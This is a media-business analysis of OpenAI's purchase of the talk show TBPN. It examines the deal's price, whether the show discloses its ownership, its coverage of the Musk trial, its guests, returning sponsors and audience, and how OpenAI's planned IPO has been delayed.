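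Two facts still support the label. OpenAI gave the staff a second job from the start, which it didn't need to do if it only wanted a show. In April it also planned to close TBPN's advertising business, the part that would have most interested an ordinary media company.

At $200 million, OpenAI paid about $18 million for each of TBPN's 11 employees. That is far more than a company would pay for a typical video producer, so nearly all the money must have been for the two hosts, the show, or both. It is hard to tell which from the price, since the hosts are most of the show.

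In his commentary for Fortune, Hunt argued that talent, media and distribution used to be separate assets but no longer are. In his view, OpenAI bought people who know how to shape a story, an audience that trusts them and a channel that reaches that audience daily, and each makes the others more valuable.

This describes TBPN before the sale well. The hosts were good at publicity, so the audience grew, and the audience attracted guests who made the hosts better known. But the parts can also damage one another, which Hunt discusses less. The hosts lose some of the audience's trust by working for OpenAI. A company that buys engineers does not have this problem, because an engineer who joins ChatGPT from NextSlide can design slides just as well when people know who pays him.

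"Acqui-hire" describes only part of what OpenAI bought. TBPN looks like a media company with a new owner until the broadcast ends at 2pm, but it looks very much like an acqui-hire once the team turns to marketing.

### Where the IPO stands in December 2026

OpenAI has not gone public. In June it confidentially filed a draft S-1, the document that describes a company's business, finances and risks for investors. The Securities and Exchange Commission, the American financial regulator, reviews such a draft before the public sees it. Telecompaper's *OpenAI submits confidential filing for IPO* reported that OpenAI announced the submission because it expected the news to leak. This was a clear case of controlling the story, and it took only a short announcement.

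At the end of June, *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn* (Dina, 2026) reported that OpenAI was considering a delay because Altman wanted a valuation of $1 trillion. In September, Altman ruled out a 2026 IPO but gave a different reason. According to *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027* (Garfinkle, 2026), he said that "given everything happening with safety" it would be an ill-advised moment to go public. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, had just resigned from Anthropic with a public warning that AI companies were moving quickly and irresponsibly, causing widespread alarm.

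Altman gave this explanation to Shontell on a *Fortune* podcast. Oreskovic had argued in April that OpenAI needed to own the medium, but Altman shared one of the most important pieces of news about the IPO on a show OpenAI didn't own. That was probably sensible, because investors would have wondered whether Coogan and Hays could press him on the delay. Shontell pressed him until he gave a year.

The third explanation is that investors were less keen than OpenAI had hoped. In September it sought $30 billion from private investors at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion, but it later reduced this to at most $20 billion at $1.25 trillion. *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026) reported the first part of the money in early November. By 1 December the company had not completed the round, and *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising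 Continues* (EconoTimes, 2026) gave the first half of 2027 as the new date for the IPO.

These explanations could all be partly true. The desire for a $1 trillion valuation can't fully explain the delay, because OpenAI has now sold shares at a higher valuation and still hasn't gone public. Altman's concern about safety may well have been sincere. But Landymore, drawing on reporting by the *Financial Times*, writes that in the same month OpenAI told investors its annualised revenue would be $50 billion, nearly $20 billion less than it had told them a month earlier. (Annualised revenue is a short period's revenue scaled up to a full year.) That lower figure would have made September an awkward time to publish accounts even if nobody had resigned from Anthropic.

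Investors' complaints also bear on Oreskovic's argument. According to Landymore, investors find OpenAI's finances opaque and worry about how fast the company spends money, after it lost $13.5 billion on its operations in the last quarter. A friendly talk show might help with investors who vaguely dislike OpenAI, but it can't do much about these complaints. These investors want more information, which a hard interview is more likely to provide than a pleasant one.

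*OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk* (Faisal, 2026) cites a financial adviser who told the *Financial Times* that none of his wealthy clients was interested in the round. Among investors, rich people who follow technology are probably the most likely to be in TBPN's audience. But one adviser's clients are a tiny sample, and AI companies' shares were falling generally. Some investors have also paid a price that values OpenAI 47% higher than in April, so its reputation cannot have collapsed.

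Anthropic went public in November at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, below the $2 trillion people first expected. Landymore says it raised $81 billion, and Faisal says more than $100 billion. Landymore attributes Anthropic's strength to the agents and coding tools it sells to businesses. This suggests that OpenAI's biggest problem with investors in 2026 was a competitor whose products companies wanted to buy, though it doesn't show that publicity is useless.

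Anthropic's IPO also suggests how little TBPN would have to help OpenAI's own IPO to justify the purchase on those grounds. If OpenAI sold $81 billion of shares in 2027 and better publicity raised the price by 0.25%, the company would receive about $200 million more, roughly what it may have paid for the show. An improvement that small is plausible but would be impossible to detect. The purchase could just as easily lower the share price if investors take it as a sign that OpenAI's managers are easily distracted.

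OpenAI's draft S-1 is still confidential, so nobody outside the company and its advisers can check whether it mentions TBPN. OpenAI has not published a later version, but it must do so before it sells shares. Investors might then learn the price, which Coogan thought OpenAI would never discuss, but the purchase is small enough that OpenAI may include it in a total for several acquisitions.

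## How the show ran after the sale, and which predictions held

Coogan and Hays announced the sale at the start of their broadcast on 2 April and had to deny that it was a prank. Hays said it was 364 days until April Fools' Day, as Michigan Public reported, and Coogan told viewers the news was real. In July Eric Newcomer, who writes a newsletter about venture capital and start-ups, asked Coogan whether he regretted the date. Coogan said he had wanted to announce the deal on 1 April because it would have been so funny, which Newcomer didn't believe at first.

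The exchange comes from the hour-long interview that Newcomer released on 28 July. Coogan had given few interviews about the sale, and Newcomer opened by saying he wanted to understand "why the heck" OpenAI had bought the show. Newcomer's own podcast competes for a similar audience, and he had been a guest on TBPN a few weeks earlier. He was friendly throughout but pressed Coogan on the price and on what the hosts tell viewers about their owner.

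### The independence clause in practice

Coogan told Newcomer that the hosts have a "big editorial independence clause" under which OpenAI "can't tell us anything", so they can do whatever they want on the show. He accepted that people would need to watch for a while before they believed it.

He presumably meant that OpenAI can't tell the hosts what to say on air. But the hosts also advise the company on marketing after the broadcast, and working with its staff can teach them what their colleagues would like to hear, even if a clause forbids instructions.

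Newcomer also asked whether people in Silicon Valley complain to Coogan about things he has said on air. Coogan said such complaints rarely reached him, and thought the team that handles guests shielded him from them. But the question was about investors and publicists, and Newcomer didn't ask whether anyone at OpenAI had complained, which would have tested the clause better.

The two men agreed that the online reaction in April had been "somewhat negative", partly because people who liked the show feared for it. Coogan attributed some of the criticism to how arguments develop on X. Once someone has posted the obvious opinion, the next person has to post the opposite one to get noticed, and this continues until every possible opinion has appeared. He had birthday parties to go to that weekend and read less of the reaction than he might have. He thought the hosts could answer the critics only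 by continuing to make a good show.

### Marketing for OpenAI

Coogan said that TBPN runs advertisements for Codex during the show and that in the afternoons the team helps with OpenAI's marketing, chiefly for Codex and business products. He thought helping OpenAI win business customers would be "complete justification for the deal". He gave no example of a customer won or a campaign the hosts had improved. He said they were only three months in and couldn't talk about everything they were working on.

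Coogan pointed out that having fewer sponsors to advise leaves more time for OpenAI. So when an advertiser stays away, OpenAI loses the income but gains time.

The marketing work relies partly on the show's guests. Coogan told Newcomer that TBPN interviews many influencers and can help a company distribute its marketing through them. If the hosts do this for OpenAI, some guests will have a reason to speak well of it on air, because they may hope for paid work from it later. This could happen without OpenAI breaking any promise to the hosts.

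Newcomer asked Coogan, half-jokingly, how the effort to make Sam Altman sound more human was going. Coogan denied being Altman's communications coach. He said that in April he had talked about their long acquaintance only to explain why he was happy to work with Altman when that was unpopular. Any such advice probably reached OpenAI through the show, he said, citing a post about Steve Jobs that people inside the company had read because it was public.

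Coogan nevertheless suggested that a chief executive talk to politicians on a programme for people who love politics, and to AI researchers on one where they can argue about whether AI will kill everyone. Ordinary customers, he said, just want to know what the app does. Newcomer objected that clips from a specialist programme reach everybody, and Coogan agreed that this was hard to avoid.

### Telling viewers who owns the show

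Coogan was least convincing on disclosure. Newcomer asked whether the hosts tell viewers that OpenAI owns the show every time they mention the company. Coogan said no, though they had mentioned the ownership on air, and asked what Newcomer would recommend.

Newcomer cited Casey Newton, who regularly reminds readers of his technology newsletter, Platformer, that his partner works at Anthropic. Newcomer thought Newton had gone overboard and that TBPN needn't go as far, but he wondered whether the hosts were doing enough and why they didn't simply show OpenAI's logo. Coogan replied that the logo was on the ticker, the strip of text and logos that runs across the screen. He added that news of the sale had spread very widely, and that when he did keep mentioning it, people told him they got it.

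Most regular viewers surely know that OpenAI owns the show. But Coogan told Newcomer that the audience is growing, and as it grows it will include more people who never saw the news in April. The ticker doesn't make the ownership much clearer to them. Newcomer observed that it displays Codex, and because the show puts sponsors' logos on every frame, a new viewer would naturally take Codex for another sponsor.

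The show's written notes also leave out OpenAI's ownership. The notes to TBPN's *Apple Sues OpenAI, Experts Sign Another AI Warning Letter*, a half-hour digest of the 13 July broadcast, list ten companies under the words "made possible by" but don't identify OpenAI as the owner, although the first story in the title is a lawsuit against OpenAI.

Newton's practice may well be tiresome to read, but TBPN could disclose much more without copying it. Mentioning the ownership for five seconds, ten times a day, would take less than one minute of a three-hour show. The hosts could also put "owned by OpenAI" on the ticker and in the show notes, which would take no airtime. Newcomer partly excused them, arguing that TBPN isn't journalism, but commentators need to disclose financial ties too.

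### The Musk trial

Within weeks of the sale, the hosts had to cover a jury trial in Oakland, California, in which their new owner was the defendant. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and gave it money in its early years, had sued the company for changing from a non-profit into a for-profit business.

Before the sale, TBPN's January episode *The Elon vs OpenAI Lawsuit and ads in ChatGPT* (2026) covered both sides of the dispute, including whether OpenAI had broken commitments to its early donors. Coogan said that after the sale the hosts would often bring in someone else to discuss a story about OpenAI. For the trial, they invited Mike Isaac of the *New York Times* because "everyone knows that he's independent".

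Isaac was a good choice. PBS's *What Did We Learn from the Elon Musk-Sam Altman Trial?* (2026) also featured Isaac after Altman won the case in May. His newspaper has sued OpenAI over copyright, so people had little reason to suspect him of working for the company.

The interview came at the end of the first week of the trial, and TBPN published a transcript. Much of it is comedy about Isaac getting up at 5 a.m., queueing outside the courthouse and forgetting his cushion, but viewers could also learn a fair amount about the case. Isaac explained that Musk was presenting himself to the jury as a man who cares about humanity, while OpenAI's lawyers argued that Musk had known about its plans all along and was suing because his own AI company had fallen behind. Isaac thought Musk's approach might work, since the mood of a case can sway a jury as well as the facts. He also described Musk's admission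 that his company had partly "distilled" OpenAI's models, meaning it had trained its own AI on their output.

The hosts' hardest questions were all about Musk's case. Coogan asked what Musk hoped to gain by calling a researcher who warns about AI as a witness, given that one more non-profit wouldn't have stopped the other companies from racing. Hays asked how Musk could reconcile calling such a witness with building the biggest computing cluster possible, and whether the testimony might backfire. These are reasonable questions, and they are close to what Isaac said OpenAI's lawyers were arguing, that Musk is a hypocrite. Neither host asked what the most damaging evidence against OpenAI was, or whether its founders had misled their donors.

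There is an innocent explanation for the interview's focus on Musk. His side had called most of the first week's witnesses, and Altman hadn't testified yet. The hosts weren't especially hostile to Musk. Coogan suggested that distilling a rival's model might be a bit like a car company taking a competitor's car for a drive, and Hays thought Musk's purchase of Twitter had worked out pretty well for him. Still, the interview shows the limits of Coogan's solution, because OpenAI's employees choose the questions even when an independent guest makes the answers more trustworthy.

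This broadcast needed a disclosure more than any other since the sale, but neither host mentioned during the interview that OpenAI owned the show, and nobody mentioned the *Times*'s lawsuit. The hosts may have disclosed the ownership elsewhere in that day's three hours. But TBPN also released the interview as a separate episode, with a description that doesn't disclose it. Someone who found only that episode would hear two friendly presenters point out weaknesses in Musk's case without learning that OpenAI, the other side in the case, paid them.

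The hosts kept following the Musk-OpenAI trial. A TBPN transcript from a later week shows them discussing at the start of the show whether it might finish early, and TBPN's *Cerebras IPO, Warsh Confirmed Fed Chair, Musk-OpenAI Trial Nears End* (2026) covered the closing arguments in mid-May. OpenAI went on to win, though, and a loss would have been more painful for them to cover.

### Whether coverage of OpenAI became softer

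Critics in April expected the hosts to go easier on OpenAI. The crudest version of this, that they would leave out bad news, turned out to be wrong. TBPN's episode listings for 13 July to 15 August give the starting time of each segment, so it is possible to work out roughly how long the hosts spent on four stories that were awkward for OpenAI:

| Date of episode | Story | Place among the day's stories | Approximate length |
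|---|---|---|---|
| 13 July | Apple sues OpenAI | First | 25 minutes |
| 22 July | The Hugging Face hack | First | 16 minutes |
| 4 August | Apple escalates its lawsuit | Third | 4 minutes |
| 6 August | OpenAI gives details of the hack | First | 9 minutes |

That totals about 54 minutes. Two segments in the same weeks on OpenAI's first device, a happier subject for the company, took about 12 minutes together. On the day of the Apple lawsuit, the hosts also interviewed Mark Gurman, the Bloomberg reporter best known for his scoops about Apple. On 3 August their guests included John Gruber, who had used his blog in April to mock the promise of independence.

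A segment's length doesn't indicate its tone, and 25 minutes on a lawsuit could all be sympathetic to the defendant. It is also hard to find a time when the hosts criticized anyone harshly. Coogan told Newcomer that they aim for "golden retriever mode", meaning friendly and positive, because they have run companies themselves and know how difficult it is. When a founder's pitch is bad, they joke about it.

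He also described how the hosts treat scandals. When the payroll company Rippling accused its rival Deel of planting a spy, they wore tuxedos for about a week, like James Bond, and made fun of both sides. But they usually end up asking whether a scandal will hurt the business. Coogan said that if the boss of one tyre company spied on another, a driver would mainly want to know whether the tyres were any good.

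A host who thinks like this will be fairly gentle with OpenAI whenever its products are good, even if nobody at OpenAI asks him to be. The prediction that coverage would soften is very hard to test, because the coverage was already soft before the sale.

Viewers might instead compare how the hosts treat OpenAI and its rivals. The hosts were willing to give Anthropic an unflattering headline before the sale. StationLM, a site that summarises podcasts, lists an episode from February, more than a month before the sale, whose title says "Anthropic Abandons Safety". That makes the title of an August episode, "Anthropic Drama", weaker evidence of OpenAI's influence than it would be on its own.

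A story that made investors doubt OpenAI's finances would be a harder test of the hosts' independence than anything in these five weeks.

### Guests from rival companies

In April, Axios doubted that TBPN could still get interviews with OpenAI's competitors. It suggested that the show might become more like ordinary company media, with OpenAI talking to its current or potential partners and investors. Semafor also expected the deal to discourage some guests from appearing.

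Before the sale, OpenAI's rivals appeared on TBPN. On the afternoon of 5 February 2026, Altman and Sholto Douglas of Anthropic were both on the show, when each company had a new model to promote.

The episode titles from mid-July to mid-August name more than 100 guests, and none of them is a well-known executive of Anthropic, Google or Meta. The hosts discussed new models released by two competitors, the first model from Thinking Machines on 16 July and Grok 4.6, from Musk's AI company, on 12 August, but no guest named on either day seems to have come from the company that released the model. This fits Axios's prediction, but the titles cover only five weeks, and Musk's staff had an obvious reason to stay away from a show owned by a company he had just lost to in court.

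Smaller competitors of OpenAI still came on the show. Amjad Masad, whose company Replit sells AI coding tools, was a guest on 29 July. Coogan said that when the hosts discussed the model Kimi K3, they invited people from the Chinese laboratory behind it to come on. He didn't think the show had yet had a prominent guest from China.

Well-known people from elsewhere in the technology industry kept coming too. TBPN interviewed Brian Chesky of Airbnb in May, and in June it broadcast from a Palantir event, where Alex Karp was a guest. Lisa Su of the chip company AMD appeared in July. Some of these guests do business with OpenAI, as Axios expected, but by 2026 it was hard to fill a technology show with people who didn't. The line in the show's notes about having "recently featured" Mark Zuckerberg doesn't establish whether he appeared after the sale, because TBPN used the same sentence before it.

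Abruscato told Television Academy in June that the team wanted to interview the heads of the seven largest American technology companies and had so far interviewed two, Zuckerberg and Satya Nadella. Those who had not yet appeared included the head of Google and Musk, who runs Tesla. Coogan told Newcomer that Musk would be interesting to have on. The sale can't have made either man easier to book, but neither had come on when the show was independent, so they aren't really guests TBPN lost.

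### The advertisers who came back

The sale cost TBPN most of its sponsors, at least for a time. Coogan told Newcomer that about ten had returned, including Ramp, whose logo was back in the top left corner of the screen. The notes to the July episode about Apple bear him out, since they name exactly ten:

- Ramp, Public and the New York Stock Exchange
- Cisco, CrowdStrike, MongoDB, Railway and Console
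- Figma and Shopify

Some sponsors had returned by late June, when the notes to TBPN's *Shifts In The Creator Economy, Kylie Jenner x Meta* included thanks to Ramp and Public.

The sponsor list used to be much longer. The pre-sale notes that mention Gemini and a list TBPN published in early March together name at least 25 sponsors. At least nine of July's ten sponsors were among these earlier ones.

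In April, SiliconANGLE wondered what Google would do about its sponsorship for Gemini, and by July Gemini was no longer a sponsor. Neither was Cognition, whose coding agent competes with Codex, or ElevenLabs, which sells AI voices. It would be odd for these companies to pay OpenAI to advertise products that compete with its own. But the payroll company Gusto and the banking software company Plaid were no longer sponsors either, and they compete with OpenAI much less, if at all. Those two may have disliked the new owner, or TBPN may not have asked them back. Coogan's wording, "we brought back like 10", is consistent with either explanation.

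Coogan also gave a different account of why the advertising had stopped. The *Wall Street Journal* had reported in April that TBPN would wind down its advertising business. Newcomer asked whether OpenAI hadn't wanted advertisements, or whether the hosts had needed to check that their sponsors were comfortable. Coogan said they had paused for the second reason. He called the sale a plot twist and said the hosts shouldn't assume that sponsors would stay, so they let them watch the show for a while first. He didn't say whether OpenAI had ever planned to end the advertising permanently. If it had, it changed its mind about the show's main source of income within three months, and it could do so again.

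Coogan said business was great and the show was still profitable. The sponsor list allows only a rough estimate of revenue, because Ramp probably pays more than most sponsors and prices may have changed. If all 25 earlier sponsors had paid the same, ten of them would bring in about $12 million a year, well short of the $30 million TBPN had expected for 2026. With a staff of about ten, the show could still easily make a profit on $12 million.

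### The size of the audience

Semafor also expected the sale to put off some viewers. Abruscato said in June that about 70,000 people watched each episode, the same figure the *Journal* had reported in April. That number was from the last time the team had checked, so it doesn't quite contradict what Coogan told Newcomer in July: "we're definitely growing. All the metrics are good." Coogan gave no figure. The audience clearly didn't vanish, but whether it grew or shrank a little is known only from what these two people, who help run the show, have said.

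Growth doesn't seem to be Coogan's main concern. Asked about his big ambition for the show, he said he wanted to protect the first hour, when he and Hays just talk, and summed this up as "don't let it die". He said the hosts don't strictly have to increase their viewing figures, because their sponsors never paid by the view.

OpenAI's money had not yet made TBPN a much bigger operation. Abruscato had hoped the sale would pay for bigger events. By late July Coogan said they had been to a few events, but he was unsure viewers would prefer an expensive trip to an ordinary day in the studio. He wanted to hold an event but didn't yet know what kind.

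### TBPN's place inside OpenAI

In April OpenAI put TBPN in its Strategy organisation, under Lehane, and that reporting line was one of the critics' main complaints. OpenAI has not publicly explained how Lehane supervises the show. Coogan said nothing in July to suggest that the arrangement had changed, but Newcomer didn't ask him whom he reports to.

The work he described reaches well beyond Lehane's department. He talked about helping anyone at OpenAI who spends money on marketing. Most of his examples were about selling products, and none were about politics. In practice, the hosts seem to have become part-time salesmen for Codex more than allies in Lehane's political fights. That may reassure viewers who worry about propaganda, but it is less reassuring for those who watch TBPN to find out which coding tool to buy.
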